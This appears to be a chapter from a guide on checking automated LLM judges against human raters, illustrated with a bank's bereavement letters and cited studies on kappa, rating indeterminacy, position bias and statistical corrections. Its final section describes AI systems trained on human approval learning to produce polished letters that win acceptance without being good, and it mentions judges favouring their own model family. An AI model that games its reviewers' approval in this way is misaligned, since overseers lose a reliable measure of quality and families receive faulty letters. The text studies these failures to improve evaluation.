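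*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the 2025 first version of a paper by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, tested this in a simulation. On 30% of items, the decision based on a single rating differed from that of the whole simulated population. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of an automated judge more than anything else the researchers varied. The exact figures depend on how they built the simulation, so the bank shouldn't expect the same ones.

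Raters do not all need to read every output. Han and colleagues gave each of 60 outputs to three of their four raters. Each rater therefore read 45 outputs, and each pair of raters had 30 in common, which was enough to compare them roughly.

### Kappa

When two people have judged the same letters, the obvious measure of agreement is the share on which they gave the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they think of the few difficult letters. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

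$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two judges' verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two members of the bereavement team judge 100 letters from an ordinary week, then 100 letters selected so that about half are unacceptable.

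| | Ordinary week | Selected letters |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | .44 | .80 |

In the ordinary week, each judge accepts 90 letters and rejects 10. By chance, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the letters and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = .44. For the selected letters, each judge accepts 50 and rejects 50, so chance agreement is 25% + 25% = 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = .80.

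The lower figure reflects how often the judges disagreed about which letters to reject. In the ordinary week, each judge rejected ten letters, but only five of those were the same. When one judge rejected a letter, the other rejected it only half the time. Someone who accepted all 100 letters without reading them would also agree with either judge 90% of the time, but would get a kappa of zero.

But a lower kappa doesn't mean that the judges did worse. Suppose each judge misjudges about 5% of the acceptable letters and about 5% of the unacceptable ones, and they make their mistakes independently. We would then expect exactly the results in the right-hand column if half the letters are unacceptable, and those in the left-hand column if about 5% are. The same two people, judging equally well, would get a kappa of .80 in the first case and .44 in the second. Common labels for kappa, such as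 "substantial" for .80 and "moderate" for .44, are misleading here.

Rejections are less reliable, however, when unacceptable letters are rare, because mistakes about good letters then make up a large part of all rejections. With the error rate above, about half of each judge's rejections in the ordinary week would be wrong, compared with about 5% for the selected letters. So if a system produces few unacceptable letters, the bank should get a second opinion before treating a rejection as a fault in the system.

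Rare faults also make kappa imprecise. A rough calculation gives a range of about .12 to .77 for the ordinary week and .68 to .92 for the selected letters. An evaluator can add doubtful letters to the sample to find out whether judges can tell good from bad, but the acceptance rate in that sample can't be used to estimate the rate for the bank's ordinary letters. Publishing all four counts is best, because readers can calculate the other figures from them.

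### The same rating for different reasons

Judges who give the same rating may have different reasons for it. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compared two human cybersecurity experts with two automated judges. All four rated 71 short technical explanations against the same rubric and justified their ratings. Cotoranu used software to measure how similar the justifications were in meaning. The human experts' justifications varied more than the automated judges' did, even when the experts had given the same rating.

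This was an exploratory study with only two people. The automated judges may also have seemed similar partly because language models tend to write similarly. Since people often work out their reasons after reaching a verdict, two different justifications may have the same cause.

Still, the result is a good reason to read the comments on outputs that everyone rejected. Suppose two readers reject a letter, one because it repeats the condolences and the other because it gives the wrong form number. Kappa counts this as agreement, although each reader missed a fault that the other found. A team that saw only the verdicts might fix the condolences but send the family the wrong form number.

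### Four sources of disagreement

When judges disagree, the cause may be a careless mistake, an unclear question, an output that can be read in two ways, or a real difference in values. Each cause calls for a different response, and a fairly simple test can help to identify it.

| Source | Example from the bank letters | Test | If the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired reader overlooks the wrong name | Ask the same person again later | Add judges and take the majority |
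| Unclear question | "Acceptable" means "harmless" to one reader and "needs no edits" to another | Reword the question or add context | Correct the instructions and judge again |
| Output that permits two readings | "We will take care of the account" could mean keeping it open or closing it | Let judges choose every answer they find reasonable | Record both answers, and rewrite the letter if it matters |
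| Difference of values | Some readers want condolences in every letter, others find them intrusive | Compare groups of judges | Report the groups separately and decide whose view counts |

When a judge rereads the letters with her earlier verdicts hidden, slips tend to disappear or turn up on different letters, but errors caused by a mistaken belief recur. A judge who thinks families have 28 days to return a form when they have 30 will wrongly reject the same letter every time, and only someone who looks up the rule will notice.

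*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two ways a question can be unclear. *Ambiguity* means the judge lacks the context to know what someone meant, and *vagueness* means nobody has properly defined a concept such as "stereotype". Adding context helps with ambiguity, but fixing vagueness requires defining the concept. To test a new wording, the bank could randomly assign half of the judges the old question and the other half the new one. If the original judges answered again, they might agree more only because they remembered the letters.

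When an output permits two readings, a single careful person can see why someone would accept it and why someone would reject it. When people disagree because their values differ, each person is fairly sure of their own answer and repeats it when asked again, but the answers vary with who the person is or what they care about.

In 2022, Nitesh Goyal and colleagues tested for such differences by having three groups of Americans rate whether the same online comments were toxic. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. Many of the comments referred to these identities, and the raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to how they rated those comments. Pooling the three groups would have hidden this. The bank could compare recently bereaved people with its own staff, or older customers with younger ones. It should choose the groups before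 looking at the verdicts, because if it tries 20 ways of dividing people, one is likely to show a difference by chance.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study outputs for which a judge may consider more than one rating correct, which they call *rating indeterminacy*. Judges are usually told to pick one rating, and in these cases their choice may depend more on their habits than on the output.

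The first version of the paper describes the process with a formula:

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

The term $\theta^*$ gives the shares of people who, after careful reading, would consider only "accept" reasonable, only "reject" reasonable, or both. $E$ adds errors caused by inattention. $F$ describes how people who find both answers reasonable choose when they must pick one. $O$ is the split of verdicts that the evaluator sees.

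Suppose 100 people judge a letter and nobody makes a mistake. Thirty think it is clearly acceptable, 20 think it is clearly unacceptable, and 50 could defend either answer. If 40 of those 50 choose "accept" when forced to pick, the result is 70 accepts and 30 rejects. Another letter might get the same result because 70 people are sure it is acceptable and 30 are sure it isn't. An evaluator who sees only the forced answers can't distinguish the two letters, and collecting thousands more answers wouldn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when nobody makes a mistake, one can recover people's real opinions only if the response options include every combination of answers they might consider defensible.

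This also affects how an automated judge compares with people. A model might judge the letter exactly as the 100 readers do, but choose "reject" four fifths of the time when it judges both answers reasonable. It would then accept the letter in 40% of runs, while 70% of the readers accept it. The model would appear to disagree with the readers about the letter, although it differs only in how it breaks ties. A worse model may look better if it happens to break ties as people do.

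Guerdan and colleagues compared methods of choosing an automated judge on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models. The usual method forces people to choose one answer, while theirs lets people give several. In the worst case, judges selected with the usual method performed 31% worse than those selected with theirs.

A case study in the first version shows how sensitive the results can be. It uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the rating categories combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows what share of the people who chose it would also have considered "toxic" a reasonable answer. When Guerdan and colleagues raised the assumed share from 0 to 5%, the number of comments that counted as toxic doubled. At 30%, Mistral Small replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best of the five automated judges. The researchers argued that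 30% was plausible because two of the models gave answers consistent with it, but that is weak evidence about how people would answer.

An evaluator can easily fix this by letting judges tick every answer they find reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option that means "I could defend either answer". For a yes-or-no question, the two methods give the same information. In the simulation, one rating per item with a "maybe" option did as well as three ratings without it. Real judges may choose "maybe" to avoid thinking, so the bank could ask anyone who chooses it to write down both readings.

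### When to count votes

Majority voting works well for slips. If three judges each make mistakes independently on 10% of letters, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. Adding judges brings the majority closer to the verdict each would give when fully attentive.

When judges disagree because their values differ, adding more judges makes the result steadier but not more correct. Suppose 60% of families want condolences in every letter and 40% find the repetition painful. A majority of 101 randomly chosen family members will favour condolences about 98% of the time. The evaluator would then record the letters as acceptable, and the results would not show that 40% of families find them painful. If the bank happened to recruit its panel mostly from that 40%, it would get the opposite verdict, which would look just as firm.

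Keeping every verdict avoids this. The bank can then decide what share of objections is too many, and it need not be half. It might refuse to send any letter that more than one reader in ten finds hurtful. Guerdan and colleagues treat this threshold as a policy decision, which more ratings cannot settle.

Some researchers also train models on the full range of answers. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Image classifiers trained on all the labels performed better on unfamiliar pictures than classifiers trained on a single label per photograph. According to Guerdan and colleagues, people who check automated judges seldom use this approach.

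One reason may be that measuring a split takes far more judges than finding a majority. Even if only 37% of readers would accept a letter, three randomly chosen readers will all accept it about 5% of the time. The bank could collect three verdicts on most letters and twenty or more on a few that represent a recurring dispute, such as whether to repeat condolences.

### Food inspectors with one rulebook

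Ho's study of food inspectors in King County shows how much trained people can disagree when they apply the same written rules, and what discussing their disagreements can change. Starting in 2014, Ho and Elias, the manager of the county's food programme, randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Both scored the same kitchen independently, then compared scores. At weekly meetings, the group discussed the rules that had caused the most confusion. The other inspectors worked as before.

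The two inspectors cited major items of the health code differently in about 60% of joint visits. A visit counted if they differed on even one item, so the rate of disagreement per item could be much lower. For example, if an inspection covered 20 items and the inspectors agreed on each with a probability of 95.5%, they would differ on at least one item in 60% of visits. But one citation can change a restaurant's rating, so the 60% figure is the relevant one for its owner.

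The written rules left much to the inspectors' judgement. A health code may require "adequate spacing" between foods, for instance, without saying how much is adequate. Two Seattle inspectors watched the same restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. Inspectors sometimes disagreed about the size of a risk, and sometimes agreed about the risk but not about how the code applied to it. The federal model code is already nearly 800 pages long, so more detail might not have helped.

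Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. With peer review, inspectors found 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited anything before, so the differences between inspectors shrank. Random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused the change. But the programme included new guidance and training as well as joint visits, and the study can't show which mattered most.

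Greater consistency also doesn't prove greater accuracy, since a group can agree on a mistake. The bank could run a similar exercise by having pairs of readers judge 20 letters separately, record their verdicts and then discuss the letters they disagree on. It should measure agreement using the verdicts from before the discussion. To see whether the discussion helped, it should test the readers on new letters, as Ho did with new inspections.

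Ho and Elias report that substantial differences between inspectors remained after peer review. The county therefore based its public ratings on each restaurant's last four routine inspections. It stopped at four because including more improved predictions only slightly. It also continued peer review for all its inspectors every month or two.

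## Checking an automated judge against people

Suppose the bank's system drafts 10,000 letters a month. The bereavement team can read only a few hundred of them, so the bank would like an automated judge to assess them all. To check whether it can rely on the judge, the bank needs *reference labels*, the team's own verdicts on some of the same letters. Evaluators often report only the share of outputs on which the judge and the people agree, but a judge can score well on that measure and still pass most of the bad letters.

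### Setting up the judge

According to *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator gives an automated judge the output, the criteria and, if there is one, a correct answer for comparison. The evaluator also decides whether the judge should score one output, compare two or rank several. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement.

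*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, used automated judges to check feedback that AI systems had written on students' faulty Python programs. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results and the feedback. The researchers told it to list the student's mistakes, compare the two versions, write a short analysis of each piece of feedback, and only then label it "valid" or "invalid". People do better when they give the verdict first, but a language model produces its text in order, so its analysis can influence the verdict only if it writes the analysis first.

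Even in this simple arrangement, about 9.7% of the feedback got no usable label, sometimes because the judge misquoted the feedback it was assessing. An evaluator has to decide how to handle these cases, because counting them as rejections makes a system look worse than it is.

### Eighty per cent agreement

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people roughly 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from this and later studies that, on subjective tasks, well-instructed automated judges agree with people at least as well as people agree among themselves.

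Newer models have hardly changed the figure. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers that Zheng's group used, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs. Their accuracy varied widely on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The table shows six of the judges.

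| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | .511 | .841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | .489 | .875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | .465 | .283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | .457 | .606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | .437 | .578 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | .406 | .289 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench, as measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. So a judge that shares people's preferences among chatbot answers may be bad at noticing when an answer is wrong. The bank needs both abilities and should test them separately.

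Norman and colleagues attribute the large difference between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance, but chance would produce a much smaller one. They describe three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) that are about equally common. Chance agreement would then be one third, and raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about .77 instead of .51. A likelier explanation is that their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The familiar 80% or 85% may therefore describe only the pairs on which people had a clear preference.

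### A judge that accepts almost everything

In the Singapore study, 14 models judged feedback from six AI systems on 366 faulty programs. Human experts had already classified the feedback and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the automated judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false reject rate was below 4% and their false accept rate was above 75%.

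Average agreement hides this failure because there was so little invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on

$$0.925 \times 0.96 + 0.075 \times 0.25 = 0.907$$

or 90.7% of the feedback. A program that accepted everything without reading it would agree on 92.5%. The judge that caught the most invalid feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of it but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which works out at about 82% agreement. Anyone who chose a judge by average agreement would have ranked these three in the wrong order for finding errors.

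Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried rejecting any feedback that at least four judges had rejected. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. After some repairs to the missing labels, it estimated each system's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points.

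That accuracy comes mostly from errors that cancel out. Out of 100 pieces of feedback, the rule would pass about five invalid ones and reject about four valid ones, so its count of valid feedback would be nearly right. But almost two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. An evaluator who only wants to know a system's average quality might accept this, but a bank that wants to stop particular letters could not.

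The study covers one kind of task, and its newest judges date from 2025. The instructions presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's work. They included a warning that it might be invalid, but the judges might still have been stricter with an unnamed author. The judges were also not lenient in every case. In the largest error, one judge underestimated a system's share of valid feedback, putting it at 75.2% when the experts put it at 92.8%.

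### Stable scores can be wrong

Running a judge several times shows whether its scores are stable, not whether they are right. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models small enough to run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. Yet LLaMA's scores had a correlation of only .275 with the average ratings of nine people, and were on average 23 points higher. Qwen's had a correlation of only .340 and were on average 9.5 points higher.

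The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (.531) than either set did with the people's ratings, so agreement between two automated judges is weak evidence that both are right. These figures show that consistency and accuracy need separate tests. They don't predict how a current judge would perform, because both judges are old, small models and the answers they scored came from GPT-2, a model from 2019.

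A judge's scores can also correlate highly with people's scores without matching them. If a judge marks every answer 0.3 points too low, its scores still rise and fall with people's, so the correlation can be nearly perfect. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, therefore checked correlation first and then agreement, using kappa. They compared 54 models with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least .80 with the experts, but only 27 of these also agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better.

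That is a much better result than Tiwari's, and the task probably explains part of the difference. The judges in *Judge's Verdict* received the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it, whereas the bank has no correct letter to give its judge.

Even real agreement with reference labels may have little to do with the quality in question. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the relevant quality reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. A judge of the bank's letters could do something similar if, for example, the unacceptable letters happened to be short. The bank can test for this with edited pairs like letters 6 and 7, which differ only in their condolences. The judge's verdict should change when the team's does and stay the same when someone changes the font or replaces a word with a synonym.

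### Accurate on one criterion, wrong on another

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares scores from people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations between customers and automated telephone agents. The researchers work for Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. In the telephone-company conversations, people and the two models gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns: .875 from people, .963 from GPT-4.1 and .985 from GPT-5. For safety around irreversible actions, people gave .993, while GPT-4.1 gave .199 and GPT-5 gave .186.

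Singh and colleagues think the rubric's wording was part of the problem. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the safe course is often to transfer the call to a person. The judges sometimes gave the agent credit for this and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. On other criteria, they were too generous. People scored the agent .051 for reaching the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error, while the judges gave it .270 and .317. Averaging the scores across all criteria would have hidden both the harshness and the leniency.

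The safety gap was much smaller in the retail conversations, where people gave an average of .694 and the models gave .511 and .433. The retail figures are also less reliable, because one annotator's averages are identical in all three experimental conditions on every criterion. The study compares only average scores. Two judges can disagree about nearly every conversation and still have the same average, so even the close match on efficiency doesn't prove that the models can judge individual conversations.

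### Position, length and family

When a judge compares two outputs, their order can affect its choice. To measure this, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. A judge that ignored order would score 0, and one that always chose the first output would score .5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored .004, but GPT-5.4 scored .083, Gemini 2.5 Flash .125 and Qwen 3 8B .192. Position bias can be negligible in one model and serious in another from the same company.

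Qwen 3 8B also had the highest consistency in the study, .992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it repeated the same biased choices each time. Order mattered more on harder questions. When the order changed, the typical judge reversed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same output both times. The bank can avoid the problem by asking the judge whether each letter is acceptable, one letter at a time.

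Judges' preference for longer answers seems to have become a smaller problem. According to Norman and colleagues, research from around 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in scores to this preference. In their own tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below .011) for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, since longer answers are often better and even a fair judge should favour them somewhat. Norman and colleagues used one set of instructions and warn that others may give different results. The bank could add a sentence with no useful information to 50 letters and see whether its judge becomes more likely to accept them.

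A judge may also favour outputs from its own model or model family. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this *self-enhancement bias* but does not estimate its size, and Norman and colleagues did not measure it. This bias may explain why agreement in GDPval was lower for work by OpenAI's more capable models, although that work may also have been harder to judge.

Human verdicts can help show whether a judge scores a system higher out of favouritism or because its outputs are better. Suppose the team accepts 70% of the letters from each of two systems, while the judge accepts 93% from the system in its own family and 89% from the other. Since the team found no difference in quality, the judge's four-point gap suggests favouritism. But at the error rates used below, with 500 letters from each system, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly six points. Using a judge from a family that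 isn't in the comparison is easier.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

Suppose 70% of the bank's 10,000 letters are acceptable, and its judge resembles those in Singapore, accepting 96% of the acceptable letters and 75% of the unacceptable ones.

| | Acceptable letters | Unacceptable letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 6,720 | 2,250 | 8,970 |
| Judge rejects | 280 | 750 | 1,030 |
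| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The judge reports that 89.7% of the letters are acceptable. In general, if $\theta$ is the true share of acceptable letters, $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts, and $b$ is its false accept rate, then it reports

$$r = a\theta + b(1-\theta) = 0.96 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.897$$

If the bank knows $a$ and $b$, it can solve the equation for $\theta$ and recover the truth:

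$$\theta = \frac{r-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.897-0.75}{0.96-0.75} = \frac{0.147}{0.21} = 0.70$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

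The correction is sensitive to small errors because the judge's acceptance rate varies so little with quality. The judge would accept 75% of the letters from a system that wrote nothing acceptable and 96% from a perfect one, a range of only 21 points. A system that improved from 70% to 80% would raise the judge's figure by only 2.1 points. Correcting that figure means dividing by 0.21, which magnifies any error in it almost five times. If the judge accepted 90.7% of the letters instead of 89.7%, the corrected figure would be 74.8% instead of 70%.

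The bank also has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from letters the team has read. A random sample of 500 would contain about 150 unacceptable letters, so the estimate of $b$ could easily be wrong by five points. If the bank believed $b$ was 0.70, it would calculate the true rate as 76%.

Lee and colleagues' formula for the combined uncertainty gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way in this case. The team's verdicts alone, on the same 500 letters, would give a margin of about 4 points. The bank would do better to report the team's acceptance rate and ignore the 10,000 automated verdicts.

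Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human labels alone, assuming that automated verdicts are free and unlimited. Their result implies that a judge equally good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable outputs must classify at least 85% of each correctly. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

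### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction avoids dividing by a small number. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. It starts from the judge's average on all the outputs and adds the average difference between people and judge on a smaller sample:

$$\hat\theta = \text{mean of } J \text{ on all letters} + \text{mean of } (H - J) \text{ on the sample}$$

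Here $J$ is 1 if the judge accepts a letter and 0 if it rejects it, and $H$ is the same for the team. Suppose the team reads 500 letters. It rejects 110 that the judge accepted and accepts 15 that the judge rejected, so the average difference is (15 − 110)/500 = −0.19. The estimate is then

$$0.897 - 0.19 = 0.707$$

or about 71%. The margin of error is about 4 points, roughly a third of the margin with the first correction. But 4 points is also what the team's 500 verdicts give on their own, so this judge still adds nothing. If it accepted 95% of the acceptable letters and only 10% of the unacceptable ones, the margin would shrink to about 2.4 points. The bank would need some 1,400 human verdicts to achieve that without a judge.

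The 500 letters must be a random sample of the 10,000, because the method relies on the average difference being the same in both. Suppose the bank instead selects 250 acceptable letters and 250 unacceptable ones to study the judge's mistakes. The judge will wrongly accept about 188 of the unacceptable letters and wrongly reject 10 of the acceptable ones. The average difference will be about −0.36, and the estimate will fall to 54%, although the 10,000 letters and the judge have not changed.

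The first correction works with that sample. Lee and colleagues show that it depends only on how often the judge accepts each kind of letter, so the proportions of the two kinds in the sample don't matter. But the letters of each kind have to be typical. If the bank collects its unacceptable letters from past complaints, their faults may be unusually obvious. The judge might pass only half of them, and the bank would then calculate that 86% of its letters were acceptable.

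The same problem arises when the bank changes its drafting system and keeps the old error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one set of human labels between models can bias a comparison of them. Suppose 70% of the new system's letters are also acceptable, but its bad letters are more fluent, so the judge passes 80% of them instead of 75%. The judge will pass 91.2% of the new letters overall. With the old rates, the first correction gives 77%, which looks like a seven-point improvement even though the share of acceptable letters has not changed. The bank needs fresh human labels for each system it compares.

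### May a model replace a reader?

Sometimes an organisation wants to know whether a model could take one person's place on a panel, rather than an estimate for the whole system. Calderon and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person did. They tried six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace people.

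The original test was for panels in which everyone had judged every item. Many projects instead divide the items among their judges, as Han, Shin and colleagues did, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such projects. It draws a random set of items and several human verdicts for each one, then replaces one of those verdicts with the model's. It measures agreement in the all-human panel and in the mixed panel, and repeats this many times with new draws. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

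An automated judge can seem almost as good as a colleague when measured by percentage agreement, but much worse when measured by kappa. In the ordinary week described earlier, when about 5% of the letters were unacceptable, two team members agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of .44. A team member and the automated judge, with the same error rates as before, would agree on about 88%, with a kappa of only about .13.

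Passing the test shows only that a model agrees with this panel, and its scores may reflect the panel's mistaken beliefs. The test is also insensitive to rare faults. A model that misses the one letter in 200 addressed to the dead man agrees with the panel almost as often as a model that catches it.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Another approach is to let the judge decide the easy cases and send the rest to people. In 2024 Jaehun Jung and colleagues proposed a version with a statistical guarantee. The judge estimates its confidence in each verdict, and the verdict is accepted only if that confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the procedure gives no verdict and a person can decide. The evaluator sets the threshold using examples with human labels, so that accepted verdicts reach a chosen level of agreement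 with people.

Disagreement between automated judges can show which cases are doubtful. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four models judged the same 300 conversations, in which AI systems discussed controversial topics. Any two judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where it was unclear whether the system had taken a side. Human reviewers can usefully focus on such cases.

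Sending cases to people when automated scores disagree fails if the scores are consistently wrong. In the Singapore study, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so this method would not have caught any of it. Comparing repeated runs of one judge has the same weakness. Tiwari's LLaMA judge gave scores that were 23 points too high on average, but it nearly always gave exactly the same score when rerun, so comparing the runs would have given almost no warning.

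Jung's guarantee doesn't remove this danger. It covers the judge's average performance on cases like the labelled ones, and even when that average is high, the judge can still be wrong about every letter in some group. The average is also little evidence of how well the judge will score a new system that makes different mistakes.

The bank should therefore have people read a random sample of the letters the judge was sure about. The Singapore judges unanimously accepted 58% of the valid feedback. If 14 judges treated the bank's letters the same way, they would unanimously accept about 4,060 acceptable letters and 780 unacceptable ones, so about 16% of the unanimous accepts would be bad. If the team read 25 of these at random, it would have only about a 1% chance of finding no bad ones. Reading a sample won't find all 780, but it will show the bank that the judge's confident verdicts are unreliable.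 For criteria on which the judge has done badly, such as safety in the telephone study, it is better to send every case to a person, however confident the judge is.

### Consistency, coverage and cost

One advantage of automated judges, as He and colleagues point out, is that they don't get tired, so they score the last letter the same way as the first. This consistency is useful for comparing two versions of a system, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistake about both. It lasts only while the judge's underlying model stays the same, and Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. The bank should therefore keep a set of letters with known verdicts and run the judge on them regularly.

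An automated judge costs very little to run. Norman and colleagues list prices from $0.15 to $5 per million *tokens*, the pieces of words in which providers measure text, as of April 2026. If each letter, with the customer's message and the instructions, takes 1,500 tokens, judging 10,000 letters costs between about $2 and $75, plus a little for the verdicts. People taking three minutes a letter would need 500 hours. The difference is greater for longer material, since Singh and colleagues report that a human evaluator took 24 to 36 minutes per conversation.

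Even a weak judge can help find rare faults, because it can check every letter. Suppose ten of the 10,000 letters promise a payment that the bank can't make. A random sample of 500 letters has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A judge that catches only a quarter of such letters has a 94% chance of rejecting at least one, but someone then has to read the rejected letters to find it.

For the bank's judge, that would be a sensible use of the team's time. Of the 1,030 letters it rejects, 750, or 73%, are unacceptable, compared with 30% of all letters. Its acceptances are much less informative, because 25% of the accepted letters are unacceptable too. The team could therefore read every rejected letter and a random sample of the accepted ones, but it shouldn't send a letter merely because the judge accepted it.

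## When the system has learned what people approve of

All the corrections for an automated judge assume that the bereavement team's verdicts are right. But developers often train AI systems on human approval, and a system trained this way can learn what makes people accept a letter without learning what makes it good. The team's verdicts then become less reliable, and comparing the automated judge with them won't reveal the problem.

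### How a cue loses its value

A reader with three minutes for a letter can't check everything in it, so she relies on *cues*, features that usually accompany quality. Polished wording is one, because people who are careful with their sentences tend to be careful with the deadline too.

Suppose 70% of the bank's letters are good, and 80% of the good letters but only 30% of the bad ones are polished. The bank then trains its system on the readers' approval. Afterwards, 80% of the bad letters are polished too, and nothing else has changed.

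| Out of 1,000 letters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good and polished | 560 | 560 |
| Bad and polished | 90 | 240 |
| Good but unpolished | 140 | 140 |
| Bad and unpolished | 210 | 60 |
| Chance that a polished letter is good | 560/650 = 86% | 560/800 = 70% |
| Chance that an unpolished letter is good | 140/350 = 40% | 140/200 = 70% |

After the training, the reader learns nothing from the wording, because she could have said "70%" without opening the letter. In general, a cue changes the odds that a letter is good as follows:

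$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{bad})}$$

The last fraction is the factor by which the cue changes the odds. Here it falls from 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, to 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the cue no longer changes them.

A reader who accepts every polished letter would accept 65% of the letters before the training and 80% after it. The bank would see an improvement of 15 percentage points, an example of Goodhart's law in which the target is the reader's approval. Her experience doesn't protect her, because she learned what polish means from letters that people wrote, and the stable relationship that Kahneman and Klein require for trustworthy intuition no longer holds. The example is extreme, since real training would probably make some letters better too, and clear wording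 itself benefits families.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this kind of loss on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were common, a one-standard-deviation increase in how well a proposal was tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. Once language models could write the proposals, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

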